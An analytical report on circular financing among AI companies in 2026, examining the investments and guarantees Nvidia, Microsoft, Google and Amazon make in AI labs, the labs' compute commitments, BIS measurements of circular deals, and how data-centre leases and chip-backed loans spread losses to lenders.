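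Nvidia has made many more promises of this kind. Osmonbekov reported that its future commitments to neoclouds came to $32bn in October 2026, and that it had guaranteed $118bn of other companies' obligations. A data centre project in Ohio, which will use Nvidia equipment, accounts for $105bn of the guarantees. Nvidia will probably never pay most of the guaranteed amount, since a guarantor pays only if the borrower or tenant does not. But the guarantees are twice as large as the share purchases made over nine months, which received most of the attention.

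Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, put Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540bn. The guarantees and the commitments to neoclouds account for $150bn of that. The other $390bn appears to be mostly commitments to the companies that make Nvidia's chips and parts. Those commitments are an ordinary cost of meeting orders, but Nvidia would still owe the money if the orders stopped.

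### How much of the purchases the suppliers' money could cover

For four of the relationships, we know both the supplier's investment and the lab's promised spending. Comparing the two shows the largest share of the spending that the supplier could be funding. The figures for Google and Amazon exclude their investments before 2026.

| Supplier and lab | Supplier's investment | Lab's promised purchases | Paid so far, as a share of purchases | Share if the supplier pays everything |
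|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $11.6bn paid of $13bn | $250bn | 5% | 5% |
| Google and Anthropic | $10bn paid, up to $20bn more | $121.3bn | 8% | 25% |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $5bn paid, up to $15bn more | $110bn | 5% | 18% |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Up to $5bn, partly paid | $44.9bn | Not clear | 11% |

Even if the suppliers pay everything they have offered, at least three quarters of the money for the purchases must come from elsewhere. However, the investments come early, while the purchases stretch over seven to ten years. Sean calculated that Anthropic's minimum purchases average about $16.5bn a year from Google and about $11bn a year from Amazon. Google's $30bn and Amazon's $20bn could therefore each cover nearly two years of Anthropic's minimum purchases from that supplier. A supplier's money matters most in the first years of a contract, before anyone can tell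 whether the lab will find enough customers to pay for the later purchases.

### Whether the labs can pay

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had revenue of $17bn in the three months to September 2026, up from $1.4bn a year earlier. It made an operating loss of $567m, after a profit of $974m in the previous quarter, which it blamed mainly on the high price of computing power bought at short notice. The amended S-1 lists spending commitments of $895.4bn, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

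Not all of this is as binding as a debt. The firmest part is the $276.2bn in minimums for the three cloud companies. Anthropic might also pay SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, up to $120.5bn for Nvidia-based computing power through 2029. Zinner found that either side can cancel those agreements on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027. Anthropic could therefore end them by about the middle of 2027, having paid well under half of that maximum.

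By 10 November, when Anthropic updated the filing again, its total commitments had reached $900.9bn. The largest part, about $451bn according to AIStockWire, was estimated rent on leases that had not started by the end of September. Anthropic can terminate some of these leases, and others depend on the landlord obtaining finance or permits.

The total also excludes some estimated payments, including what Anthropic expects to pay between 2028 and 2031 for more computing power based on Google's chips. The price depends on how much Anthropic's suppliers deliver. Sean put that purchase at $125bn to $150bn, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) put all the estimated payments outside the total at $150bn to $175bn.

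Anthropic looks able to meet its near-term commitments. It has to pay $69.8bn within 12 months of the end of September, roughly a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace. It had $146.6bn in cash, short-term investments and unused credit, more than twice that amount. The danger comes later, because Anthropic acknowledged in the S-1 that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, and that it expects growth to slow.

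Less is known about OpenAI, but its position looks weaker. The Next Web reported revenue of $10bn for the third quarter of 2026, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9bn. Using the same method for both companies and excluding data-centre leases, AIStockWire counted $730.4bn of signed computing contracts for OpenAI and $671.5bn for Anthropic. OpenAI's contracts equal about 18 years of revenue at the third-quarter pace, against about ten for Anthropic.

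The $730.4bn appears to consist of $300bn for Oracle, $250bn for Microsoft, about $138bn for Amazon, and $42.4bn for CoreWeave and the chip maker Cerebras combined. Since these add up to the total, the tracker seems to count nothing for the chips OpenAI plans to buy from AMD. OpenAI can cancel part of the contracts with CoreWeave and Cerebras. The public documents do not show whether it can cancel any of the other $688bn.

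OpenAI has changed its spending estimates several times. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in November 2025 that it had commitments of about $1.4tn over eight years. In February 2026 it gave investors a target of about $600bn for computing by 2030. By July it planned to spend $856bn on computing and infrastructure between 2026 and 2030, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). The later figure may cover more types of spending, but plans that change by hundreds of billions of dollars within months are poor evidence of what suppliers will eventually receive.

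In its July plan, OpenAI assumes that its revenue will rise from about $36bn in 2026 to $350bn in 2030. Even with that growth, it expects to spend $278bn more than it takes in over the five years. If revenue grows half as fast, the company would have to raise far more money, delay its purchases or persuade its suppliers to accept less.

OpenAI's own accounts show little sign of this strain. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company had no debt and only $46m of capital expenditure in a quarter. OpenAI rents nearly all its computing power, so its suppliers build the data centres and borrow the money.

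### How much revenue comes from outside the circle

A lab passes the end-user test if people and businesses outside the financing arrangements pay for its spending. One simple measure is the share of spending that revenue covers. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17bn covered about 97% of its $17.5bn in operating expenses. OpenAI's $10bn covered about 48% of its costs, if its adjusted loss is a fair guide. That was an improvement on 2025, when OpenAI took in $13bn and spent $34bn, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026).

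Some of Anthropic's revenue comes from its own investors, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all use its models. That share can't be very large. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, found that customers outside the top five provided 79% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Even if all three investors were among the top five, they would have provided at most 21%, or about $3.6bn.

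The 79% could include start-ups that pay Anthropic with venture capital. The figure rules out heavy dependence on a few suppliers, but it does not show how many customers would still pay if investors lost interest in AI. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) found that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8bn of future revenue, while Anthropic's commitments totalled hundreds of billions.

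The best evidence for OpenAI is older. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that about 70% of the company's revenue came from consumers paying for ChatGPT. That money comes from outside the circular deals, but OpenAI's customers so far cover only about half of its spending.

### The companies' replies

Nvidia defended its investments in a memo to analysts in November 2025, arguing that they were small compared with its revenue and that the companies it backed earned most of their money from customers other than Nvidia. The first claim was true at the time. Nvidia had spent $4.95bn on other companies' shares in nine months, about 3% of its revenue for the period.

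The claim is harder to defend now. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8bn for the quarter to October 2026 and $96.2bn for the quarter before. Assuming a reasonable figure for first-quarter revenue, the $58.1bn it spent on shares over the nine months equals about a fifth of its revenue for that period. Some of that money went to companies that do not buy its chips, so the share of revenue it could have funded is lower. Nvidia can easily afford the spending, since it earned a profit of $65.3bn in the latest quarter alone. Gains on its shareholdings contributed only $1.8bn before tax, so its profits do not depend on rising valuations of AI labs.

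The labs' current spending is also small compared with Nvidia's sales. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were $9.9bn in the third quarter, less than 9% of Nvidia's quarterly revenue, and some of that was for computing on Google and Amazon chips. But cloud companies buy chips in advance to meet the labs' future needs, so the labs account for more of today's chip demand than their spending suggests.

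These deals are large relative to future orders, even if they are small beside total sales. AIStockWire attributed $248bn of Amazon's computing contracts to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Amazon has agreed to invest in both. Amazon's cloud business had about $578bn of contracted future revenue at the end of September. If that total included all of the $248bn, the two labs would account for about 43% of it, close to the 45% of Microsoft's contracted future revenue that comes from OpenAI alone. Both figures support the BIS's statement that such deals make up a sizeable share of the sector's future revenue.

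The companies also argue that they cannot build fast enough to meet demand. In its May 2026 funding announcement, which its investor GIC reposted, Anthropic described its deals with suppliers as a way to expand "at the pace our customers need". Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts in November that Nvidia's suppliers were "working feverishly to build more" and might need capital to do it.

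Prices support this. Anthropic disclosed that computing power bought at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than power under its long contracts, which would be unlikely if there were a surplus. But scarcity does not show who wants the computing power or why. Anthropic spent $2.4bn serving its customers in the first half of 2026, and far more developing future models. It will recover that development spending only if the new models attract enough paying users. The companies are right that the chips would not sit idle today, but current demand is weak evidence that buyers will want as many in 2030.

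The third argument is that AI firms pay their suppliers mostly with money that did not come from those suppliers, and Anthropic's accounts support it strongly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that the company had raised $141bn and still had $131bn on hand, and that its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026. If so, investors have so far paid for only about $10bn of its spending, and its own customers have paid for nearly all the rest. Google's and Amazon's recent investments are mostly unspent, so they have not yet paid for much computing power, though they may have helped Anthropic sign larger contracts, because suppliers are more willing to build for a customer with plenty of cash.

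The argument is much weaker for OpenAI. When it announced $110bn of new funding in February 2026, $30bn was to come from Nvidia and up to $50bn from Amazon, although $35bn of Amazon's money depended on conditions. These two suppliers accounted for up to 73% of the announced sum. At the same time, OpenAI expanded its contract with Amazon's cloud business by $100bn. OpenAI later raised more from other investors, which lowered the suppliers' share. But it loses money and has to spend what it raises, so its suppliers' money is much more likely to end up paying for chips and computing power.

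Some analysts who follow Nvidia are still uneasy. James Kisner of Water Tower Research told Osmonbekov that Nvidia was "double exposed" to a slowdown, as a supplier and an investor. He also thought the company had good reason to continue, because investors had rewarded it for financing the industry. Kress said that Nvidia examines a customer's finances and plans closely before it helps to pay for a data centre. Nvidia has not published the results of those checks, and a customer that looks sound during a boom may have no other source of orders once the boom ends.

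### Terms that filings leave out

Suppliers' filings give little detail about the labs. Cape Fear Advisors, a newsletter that compares AI announcements with official documents, pointed out in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Google's and Amazon's contracts with Anthropic appeared in the suppliers' filings only as part of much larger totals. The smaller SpaceX deal was easier to see because SpaceX disclosed the price, $1.25bn a month, in its prospectus.

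One reason is that US disclosure rules are based mainly on a single year. A company normally has to report that it depends on a customer when that customer provides at least 10% of the year's revenue. A ten-year contract that has barely started can fall below that threshold even if the supplier's future depends on it. Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding It Up* (2026) found that the largest commitment to Nscale, a British neocloud, equalled 3,133 times the company's annual revenue.

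Investors can also be badly wrong about a lab that does not publish accounts. In September 2026 many believed that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $70bn a year. They had raised OpenAI's figure to make it comparable with Anthropic's, which, unlike OpenAI's, includes the full value of sales made through cloud companies. On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told investors its figure was approaching $50bn. CoreWeave's shares fell by 8% that day and Oracle's by 6%. Cape Fear Advisors searched seven affected companies' filings from that day and the next, and found no mention of OpenAI.

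Even a detailed filing may omit the terms that matter most in a crisis. A contract summary can give the minimum payment without the price per unit of computing power, so outsiders cannot check whether a supplier that invested in its customer also gave it a discount, or charged it extra to recover the money. They also cannot see whether the supplier has privately agreed to accept late payment. Whatever the contract says, a supplier can collect only what its customer is able to pay. If Anthropic or OpenAI ran short of money, Amazon or Microsoft might renegotiate the contract rather than bankrupt a company in which it held billions of dollars of shares.

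## Evidence from deal databases: how much AI financing is circular

Company filings describe a few very large deals in detail but cannot show how common such deals are across the AI industry. The BIS tried to measure this in its June 2026 report, and five economists tried again in a BIS staff bulletin in October. The bulletin's figures imply that about a quarter of recorded investment in AI firms from 2021 to 2025, by value, came in deals where at least one investor also traded with the firm. The trading partners themselves must have supplied less than a quarter, but the economists' data could not show how much less.

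### Announced commitments in the BIS graph

A graph in the BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026*, entitled "Circular AI financing is widespread", splits the multi-year commitments that companies had announced by April 2026 into circular and arm's-length financing. It has bars for AI labs, hyperscalers and chip makers, on a scale that runs to $800bn. The BIS gives no values for the bars and refers in the text only to "a sizeable share", so readers have to estimate the circular part by eye.

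The bars probably overlap, because the BIS shows commitments both as spending and as revenue. If OpenAI promises to rent $10bn of computing power from Microsoft, the deal is spending for OpenAI and revenue for Microsoft. Whatever Microsoft then pays Nvidia for chips is revenue for Nvidia. Adding up the bars could count some of the same money two or three times.

The BIS also doesn't make clear which deals it treated as circular. In the text beside the graph, it includes chip makers that take stakes and neoclouds that receive them. In the note under the graph, it mentions only hyperscalers that take stakes in labs in exchange for purchase commitments, and it classes everything else as arm's-length. Taken literally, the note would make Nvidia's $30bn purchase of OpenAI shares and its stake in CoreWeave arm's-length investments. The BIS may have used the wider definition, since chip makers have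 their own bar in the graph. If it used the narrow one, the graph understates circular financing.

Another feature of the graph probably leads it to overstate how much AI financing is circular, since even a small stake can cause a huge contract to be counted as circular. If the BIS counted all of OpenAI's $250bn commitment to Microsoft, as its note suggests, then the "circular" sum is about twenty times what Microsoft had invested.

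Announced sums can also shrink before anyone signs. Francis keeps a map of AI deals in *Is there an AI bubble?* and warns that many headline figures are only letters of intent. One set of reports in July 2026 put Nvidia's planned financing for OpenAI at $600bn, and in August it became a signed guarantee of $105bn. The BIS relied partly on company announcements and on reporting by Bloomberg, CNBC and the Wall Street Journal, so some of the commitments it cites may also shrink or prove non-binding. The same caution applies to the International Monetary Fund's figure of $1.4tn, reported in October by Stan (2026) in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*.

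### How Frost and colleagues counted deals

Frost and colleagues counted investments instead of promises to buy. They sorted 1,246 AI firms into five layers of the supply chain, using the method of a BIS working paper by Rishabh and Shreeti. They then searched PitchBook, an investment database, and found 972 relationships between 2021 and 2025 in which one AI firm had invested in another. They used FactSet, a financial data company, to find out which of these pairs also traded with each other and who supplied whom. Finally, they searched by hand for links the databases had missed.

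A relationship counted as circular if the two firms traded at any time in the same five years. Circular deals made up 16.1% of deals between AI firms by number and 46.4% by value. If companies disclosed the values of both kinds equally often, circular deals were on average about four and a half times the size of other deals between AI firms. One possible reason is that AI firms' investments focus on applications, as Rishabh and Shreeti found, and a company that makes an AI app usually needs far less money than a lab that trains large models.

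Frost and colleagues used a loose test for circularity. Bloomberg Government's *Circular AI Deals Threaten to Trip Transfer Pricing Rules* (2026) describes a circular deal as one where a company invests in a business that "then becomes a significant customer". Frost and colleagues also included customers that invest in suppliers, and they did not require the trade to be significant or to come after the investment. FactSet's data recorded whether two firms traded and in which direction, so a start-up that bought one small software licence from its investor in 2021 would count the same as a lab that spent billions on its investor's chips.

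Most AI start-ups have to rent computing power, often from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. When one of those three invests in a start-up, there is a good chance that it already supplies the start-up, even if the investment did not depend on any purchase. Some of the overlap between investors and suppliers would therefore exist even if the investment and sales teams did not coordinate.

The two measurements differ in almost every respect, so a high figure in one does not confirm a high figure in the other.

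| | BIS graph | Frost and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Announced multi-year commitments | Recorded investment deals |
| Period | Commitments as of April 2026 | Deals from 2021 to 2025 |
| Companies | Labs, hyperscalers and chip makers | 1,246 AI firms in five layers |
| When financing is circular | A hyperscaler takes a stake in a lab in exchange for purchase commitments | An AI firm that invests in the deal also trades with the target at some point in the period |
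| Result | "A sizeable share" | 16.1% of deals between AI firms, or 46.4% by value |
| Who stands behind it | The BIS | The five economists |

For Microsoft and OpenAI, the BIS would record the $250bn that OpenAI promised to spend, while Frost and colleagues would record the funding rounds in which Microsoft bought its stake. The BIS graph is better evidence of how much future revenue depends on companies with ties to their suppliers, but the October bulletin is much more useful for showing who has been funding AI firms.

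### Three kinds of circular relationship

In 64% of the circular relationships, the investor supplied the company it invested in. For example, Semafor's *Circular investment deals by major AI companies spark ‘bubble’ fears* (2025) reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had raised $20bn, partly from Nvidia, and that investors expected xAI to spend the money on Nvidia chips. Nvidia's investment would then return to it as payment for the chips.

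A customer can also invest in its supplier. For example, a cloud company might fund a young chip maker so that it can fill the cloud company's order. OpenAI's warrant from AMD comes close, although at one cent a share it provides AMD with almost no capital. Akamai, a cloud company, made a similar arrangement with Anthropic in September 2026. According to *AI 순환 거래란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), an article on the Korean site Prism Agenda, Anthropic agreed to spend $11.6bn over seven years and received the right to buy about 5% of Akamai. Anthropic earned the right to about 2% with the contract and earns the right to roughly another 1% for every further $3bn it spends.

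In the remaining type, the two companies sell to each other. Examples are Amazon and Anthropic, which use each other's services, and Nvidia and CoreWeave.

The direction of trade determines whether an investment could make demand look larger. A supplier that invests in its customer may be paying for its own sales, whereas a customer that invests in its supplier uses its own money for both the shares and the goods, so the supplier's revenue is as real as any other. AMD and Akamai are exceptions because they offered their shares as a reward for buying. Frost and colleagues appear to have left two-way trade out of the 64%. If so, suppliers were funding customers in more than 64% of the circular relationships, and the omitted ones may include some of the most important.

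### A small investor in a large funding round

When several investors join a funding round, PitchBook gives the size of the round but often not what each investor paid. Frost and colleagues therefore had to count the full value of a deal as circular if any AI firm that took part also traded with the target. This method, which they explain in their notes, can greatly inflate the headline figures.

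Suppose a lab raises $10bn, of which $1bn comes from its chip supplier and $9bn from pension funds. In the same year, AI firms make ten other investments of $1bn each in AI companies they do not trade with. Only the lab's deal is circular. It is one of eleven deals, or 9% by number, but it accounts for $10bn of the $20bn total, or 50% by value. The supplier's own $1bn is 5% of the total.

The real market's figures were similar, at 16.1% and 46.4%, but the suppliers' true share may have been higher than the 5% in the invented market. Suppliers provided only part of xAI's $20bn, but they accounted for up to 73% of the $110bn that OpenAI announced in February 2026. The error is large when a supplier is one of many investors in a round, and there is no error when it is the only investor. Without knowing how much each investor contributed, we can conclude only that trading partners provided at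 most 46.4% of the money, and less if any of the circular deals had other investors.

The same problem affects the bulletin's most quoted figure. Frost and colleagues wrote that 55.2% of incoming investment in AI firms "came from other AI firms". Their notes show that the figure is the share of investment, by value, that came in deals with at least one AI firm among the investors. If AI companies in the invented market also raised $10bn from pension funds alone, the bulletin's method would attribute $20bn of the $30bn total, or 67%, to AI firms, although they paid only $11bn, or 37%.

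Lee's headline presents the 55.2% as investment money that circulates inside the industry. That would be misleading even if AI firms had paid all of it, because most deals between AI firms involve no known trade. A cloud company that buys shares in a robotics start-up but never sells it anything cannot get its money back as revenue. The relevant figure is the share of all investment in AI firms that came in circular deals. The estimate of about a quarter comes from multiplying 55.2% by 46.4%, which gives 25.6%. This assumes that Frost and colleagues calculated both percentages from the same deals, and the result still counts whole funding rounds.

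The industry seems less closed when we look at the same deals from the investors' side. Deals with other AI firms made up 28.7% of the value of the deals in which AI firms invested. The rest went to companies outside the list of 1,246, where an AI firm was much less likely to be funding purchases of its own chips or computing power.

Frost and colleagues also count mergers and acquisitions as investment deals, and the largest US AI firms have grown partly by buying others. If a cloud company buys a start-up that already rents its servers, the deal would meet the test for circularity. But sales within a group don't count towards the group's revenue, so the purchase cannot inflate that revenue. A count that excluded takeovers would better measure the danger critics have in mind, though it could be higher or lower.

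### Circular financing that the databases miss

The bulletin is also incomplete, so the one-quarter share is not a firm upper limit on circular financing in general. Companies do not always disclose the value of a deal, and they are even less likely to publish an ordinary supply contract, especially if the customer is a small private company. Circular deals may also look so large because journalists and analysts watch large deals more closely and small ones are harder to detect.

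Some money also returns to the investor through a third company. For example, money Nvidia invests in Anthropic can return to Nvidia through Microsoft. Frost and colleagues looked only for direct trade between the investor and the company it invested in, so they would miss this case unless Nvidia and Anthropic also traded with each other.

Lee describes a similar chain around SoftBank, the Japanese investment group. SoftBank has invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI will rent a data centre in Ohio from an energy company linked to SoftBank. A search for trade between SoftBank and OpenAI would find the rent payments only if the database treated the energy company as part of SoftBank. Nvidia's guarantee for the same project would not appear in the count, because a guarantee is not an investment.

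The data also stop at the end of 2025, just before suppliers began to invest much more. Lee calculated from Nvidia's filings that its holdings in other companies rose from $35.1bn in late January 2026 to $93.9bn in late July. Rising stock prices probably account for some of that increase, but Nvidia's purchases were also many times larger than a year earlier. A count that included 2026 would almost certainly show more money in circular deals. The circular share of financing might not rise, because the labs also raised far more from other investors.

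### Why trading partners invest in each other

Frost and colleagues argue that circular financing arises because outsiders know too little about young companies and because important inputs are scarce. They see these as ordinary problems and do not treat circular financing as a sign of deception. If suppliers invest mainly because they know their customers better than a bank does, their investments should be safer on average than those of outsiders, and some sound companies would grow too slowly without suppliers' money.

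Scarcity gives both sides a reason to invest. A customer can pay for a supplier's new factory in return for being served first. A supplier that must build capacity years in advance can buy a stake in a customer to make future orders more certain. ProMarket points out that this can hurt competitors, since Nvidia might serve the labs it partly owns before their rivals. A lab might then take Nvidia's money even if a pension fund offered the same price, because the pension fund cannot help it get chips.

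When chips are this scarce, a supplier's investments in its customers can change who gets the chips without changing how many it sells. If Nvidia can make $100bn of chips this year and has orders for $130bn, giving one customer the money to order another $10bn adds nothing to Nvidia's sales this year. It may still add to the order book, which could persuade Nvidia and its suppliers to build too much capacity for later years.

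A less reassuring reason for a supplier to invest, even when it knows no more than anyone else, is that a high profit margin on its sales can outweigh an expected loss on the shares. Suppose a lab wants $10bn for shares that will be worth $18bn if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and everybody puts its chance of success at 50%. The shares are worth $9bn on average, so an outside investor refuses. A chip maker gets the $10bn back when the lab buys its chips, which cost $2.5bn to make. It therefore gains $6.5bn on average, and it would still gain on average if the lab's chance of success were 15%.

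That calculation works only if the chip maker has chips to spare. If another customer would pay $10bn in cash for the same chips, giving them up costs the chip maker $10bn, and it should be as careful as the outside investor. Nvidia's suppliers were struggling to keep up with orders in November 2026, so this motive was probably weak then. The motive would become stronger if orders slowed, and sales to customers the chip maker had funded would also do the most to hide the slowdown at that point.

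The databases don't show why a supplier invested in an AI lab. A supplier that backs a promising lab because it understands the business and one that props up a weak lab to protect its sales would both appear as an investor with a trading link. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know how the investments performed, and most of the money was invested too recently to judge.

### How much demand could disappear

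Circular ties appear in only about one in six deals between AI firms, but they matter because those deals include many of the largest. Circular financing can fairly be called widespread when measured by value rather than by number of deals.

Frost and colleagues warn that these relationships carry macroeconomic risks and make the industry harder to understand. According to Lee's summary of the bulletin, they compare the relationships to vendor financing in the telecoms boom of around 2000. Lee reports that they are also concerned about commitments that stay off a company's balance sheet and become visible only in a downturn, such as a promise to make up the difference if a leased asset loses too much value. This is a convincing explanation of how losses could arise, but the bulletin's percentages do not measure this risk because they cover investments that companies have already made and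 mostly leave out such promises.

The percentages also don't show how much demand would disappear if suppliers stopped investing. If the supplier in the hypothetical $10bn round withdrew its $1bn, another pension fund might replace it, leaving demand unchanged. But all the pension funds might withdraw too, and the lab would then have $10bn less to spend. The database entry for the round is consistent with either outcome.

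Even if we knew exactly how much each supplier had invested, we would still need to know how much came back as orders. DW quoted an analyst, Slijkerman, who thought genuine demand supported the AI boom as a whole, even though some companies might disappoint. The circular share could neither prove nor refute his view.

Nvidia could reduce the uncertainty by reporting how much it sells to companies that it has funded or whose debts it has guaranteed. Lee found no such figure in Nvidia's report for the quarter to July 2026. Investors can see what Nvidia's stakes are worth and what it earns in total, but not how much it earns from the companies it holds stakes in.

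## Evidence from debt and market prices: who would bear the losses

If Nvidia wrote off every share it bought in the nine months to October 2026, it would lose $58.1bn, less than it earned in the latest quarter alone. Its shareholders would be poorer, but Nvidia would not miss a payment. A few very rich companies like Nvidia hold most of the stakes in circular deals, so they and their shareholders would bear most of the losses if those stakes became worthless.

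Debt spreads losses beyond a company's owners, because the company owes its lenders a fixed sum on a fixed date. Suppose a company builds a data centre with $9bn of loans and $1bn from its owners. If the building turns out to be worth only $7bn, the owners lose their $1bn and the lenders lose $2bn. Those lenders may be insurers that owe people pensions, or funds that have themselves borrowed from banks.

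### From cash to borrowing

For years the five largest hyperscalers, the biggest AI spenders, hardly needed to borrow because their existing businesses earned enough to pay for new investment. They had much less debt relative to their assets than other US companies. In January 2026 Aldasoro and colleagues described how this was changing. The hyperscalers' free cash flow, the cash left after capex, had fallen below capex. This means that capex was taking more than half of the cash their operations brought in, not necessarily that they were short of cash.

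Aldasoro and colleagues still thought the risks were moderate. Spending on data centres and on factories for chips and other IT equipment came to about 1% of US GDP in mid-2025, roughly the size of the shale oil boom of the 2010s. The average private credit fund had only about 5% of its loans in AI. But they expected AI firms to borrow much more and warned that some of the new arrangements might hide debt by moving it off the balance sheet.

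A BIS staff note from March, *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), explains how those arrangements work and calls them "shadow borrowing" because the hyperscaler takes on obligations that work much like debt but mostly appear in another company's accounts. Hyperscalers also sold more than $100bn of ordinary bonds in 2025. Most of those bonds had more than five years to run, which makes the companies safer because a borrower with no debt due soon can wait out a bad year in the bond market.

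In its June report, the BIS widened the discussion to suppliers, tracking the debts of seven hyperscalers and 43 infrastructure providers, including builders, power and cooling companies and neoclouds. By 27 October, the shift that Aldasoro and colleagues had mostly expected was well under way. Eren (2026) wrote in *Building AI on credit*, another BIS staff bulletin, that long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements were paying for a rising share of AI capex.

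The June report sounds much more worried than the January bulletin, but the two are compatible. Aldasoro and colleagues assessed the risk at the time, while the BIS described the damage that could follow if AI fell short of expectations. However, their assessment rested partly on low debt, so it is less reassuring after ten more months of borrowing.

### How a data-centre lease works

A hyperscaler and an investment firm set up a special purpose vehicle (SPV), in which the hyperscaler usually holds a minority stake. The SPV raises most of its money by selling bonds privately to insurers, private credit funds and other institutions, and banks may provide extra funding lines. It then builds the data centre and rents it to the hyperscaler. The rent pays the interest and gradually repays the bonds.

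This lets the hyperscaler pay a yearly rent instead of one very large bill. Under US accounting rules, it adds the lease to its balance sheet only when the lease starts, and counts only the years for which it is reasonably certain to stay. A short lease with options to renew therefore keeps the recorded debt small. But few investors would buy a 24-year bond backed by only four years of rent, so the hyperscaler may add a residual value guarantee. This is a promise to pay the SPV if the hyperscaler leaves and the building has lost too much value.

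In the following invented example, the hyperscaler leaves while the SPV still owes $8bn, and the data centre sells for only $5bn.

| $bn | No guarantee | Guarantee capped at $2bn | Guarantee capped at $4bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt still owed | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Sale price | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Hyperscaler pays | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Lenders lose | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The SPV's owners lose their whole stake in all three cases. The lenders' loss depends almost entirely on the guarantee, so two leases with the same rent can carry very different risks. Outsiders often cannot see terms like this guarantee.

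Meta's Hyperion project in Louisiana is one of the largest deals of this type. According to The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026), the $27bn data centre is 20% owned by Meta and 80% by Blue Owl, a private credit firm, and was financed with bonds that run for about 24 years. When Meta announced the venture in October 2025, it disclosed that its leases would initially last four years, with options to extend. It also gave a capped residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operation.

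If the leases start in 2029, as Meta planned, Meta could first leave them in 2033, when the bonds would still have about 16 years to run. It would then lose its stake and might owe a large sum under the guarantee. Blue Owl's investors could lose their 80% stake. The bondholders would lose money only if the sale price and Meta's payment together fell short of the remaining debt. Meta named the bond manager Pimco as a buyer of the bonds, so some of that loss would fall on savers who own bond funds.

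Meta's right to leave is therefore less of a threat to lenders than it sounds. Meta would be most likely to leave if AI had disappointed, but the campus would then be worth little and the guarantee would cost Meta the most. For most of the period, the lenders ultimately depend on Meta's ability to pay. Their protection is weaker after 16 years, when the guarantee ends, although the SPV should have repaid much of the debt by then.

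The Straits Times article argues that moving such risks off balance sheets repeats a mistake from before the 2008 crisis. The comparison is fair on disclosure, but the funding differs. In 2007, many of the banks' off-balance-sheet vehicles had bought long-term mortgage securities with loans that they had to renew every few weeks or months. When lenders refused, the vehicles collapsed or the banks had to rescue them. Hyperion's bondholders cannot demand early repayment, so a panic among investors would lower the price of the bonds without forcing anyone to sell the campus.

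Hyperion is also not an example of circular financing, because Blue Owl sells Meta no chips or computing power. But one project can combine a lease with a circular deal, as in the Ohio data centre that OpenAI plans to rent with the help of Nvidia's $105bn guarantee. The guarantee makes the lenders much safer, but they still depend on Nvidia's profits, which come from the same boom as the rent.

### Loans secured on chips

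Aldasoro and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the building accounts for a quarter of a data centre's cost and the computing equipment for the rest. Hyperion's $27bn covers buildings, power, cooling and network connections, but not the chips. Chips are also worse collateral than buildings, because a building with a large power supply can serve a new tenant for decades, while newer chips may make old ones nearly worthless in a few years.

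CoreWeave, the largest of the neoclouds, explained in its March 2025 prospectus how it borrows against chips. It first signs a contract to supply a customer with computing power, for about four years on average. A subsidiary holds the contract, and lenders commit to a loan that the subsidiary can draw in stages as it buys the chips, with the chips and the contract as security. The customer's payments cover running costs first and then the loan, and CoreWeave keeps the rest. It agreed loans of this kind for up to $2.3bn in 2023 and $7.6bn in 2024.

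The resale price of chips hardly matters to lenders as long as the customer pays. Microsoft, which provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, is among the companies most likely to pay. But in July 2025 CoreWeave arranged to borrow another $2.6bn to buy equipment for its contract with OpenAI, which was losing money, so the lenders on that loan had much more reason to care about the chips' resale price.

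Suppose a subsidiary borrows $8bn to buy $10bn of chips and repays $2bn a year. If the customer fails after one year, the subsidiary still owes $6bn. If it can sell the chips for half of what it paid, the lenders get $5bn back and are $1bn short. If other neoclouds are selling at the same time and the chips fetch a quarter of their original price, the lenders are $3.5bn short. They may have a claim on the parent neocloud for the rest, but it may have little to pay them with after losing a major customer.

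Nvidia's promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity makes this outcome less likely, because it provides a replacement customer. It would also shift some of the lenders' losses back to Nvidia. Such circular support can protect lenders during a downturn, provided that the supplier can still afford to keep its promises.

### How lenders could end up with the same security

A borrower can pledge several assets from a finished AI data centre, including the building, the chips, the lease and the customer contracts, and different lenders often finance each one. In double pledging, the borrower pledges the same asset to more than one lender, and each believes it has the first claim. With a second mortgage, by contrast, the later lender knows it ranks behind the earlier one and charges more for the risk.

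This can happen without fraud. A lender to a building's owner might take a claim on everything inside it, while another lender takes a claim on the chips a tenant has installed there. Or one lender might take a claim on a neocloud's customer contract, while another takes a claim on all payments into the bank account the customer pays into. US lenders register their claims in public records, but those records list claims by the borrower's name and may describe the collateral only in general terms. If a company moves chips between subsidiaries, a lender that searches under the new owner's name may not find the old claim.

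Suppose two lenders each lend $4bn against the same $5bn of chips. Each thinks its loan has a comfortable margin, but the chips are backing $8bn of debt in total. If the chips later sell for $3bn, the lender with the better legal claim takes all of it and loses $1bn, while the other loses its full $4bn. Each lender expects to lose only $1bn, and neither knows which of them will lose more until a court decides who ranks first.

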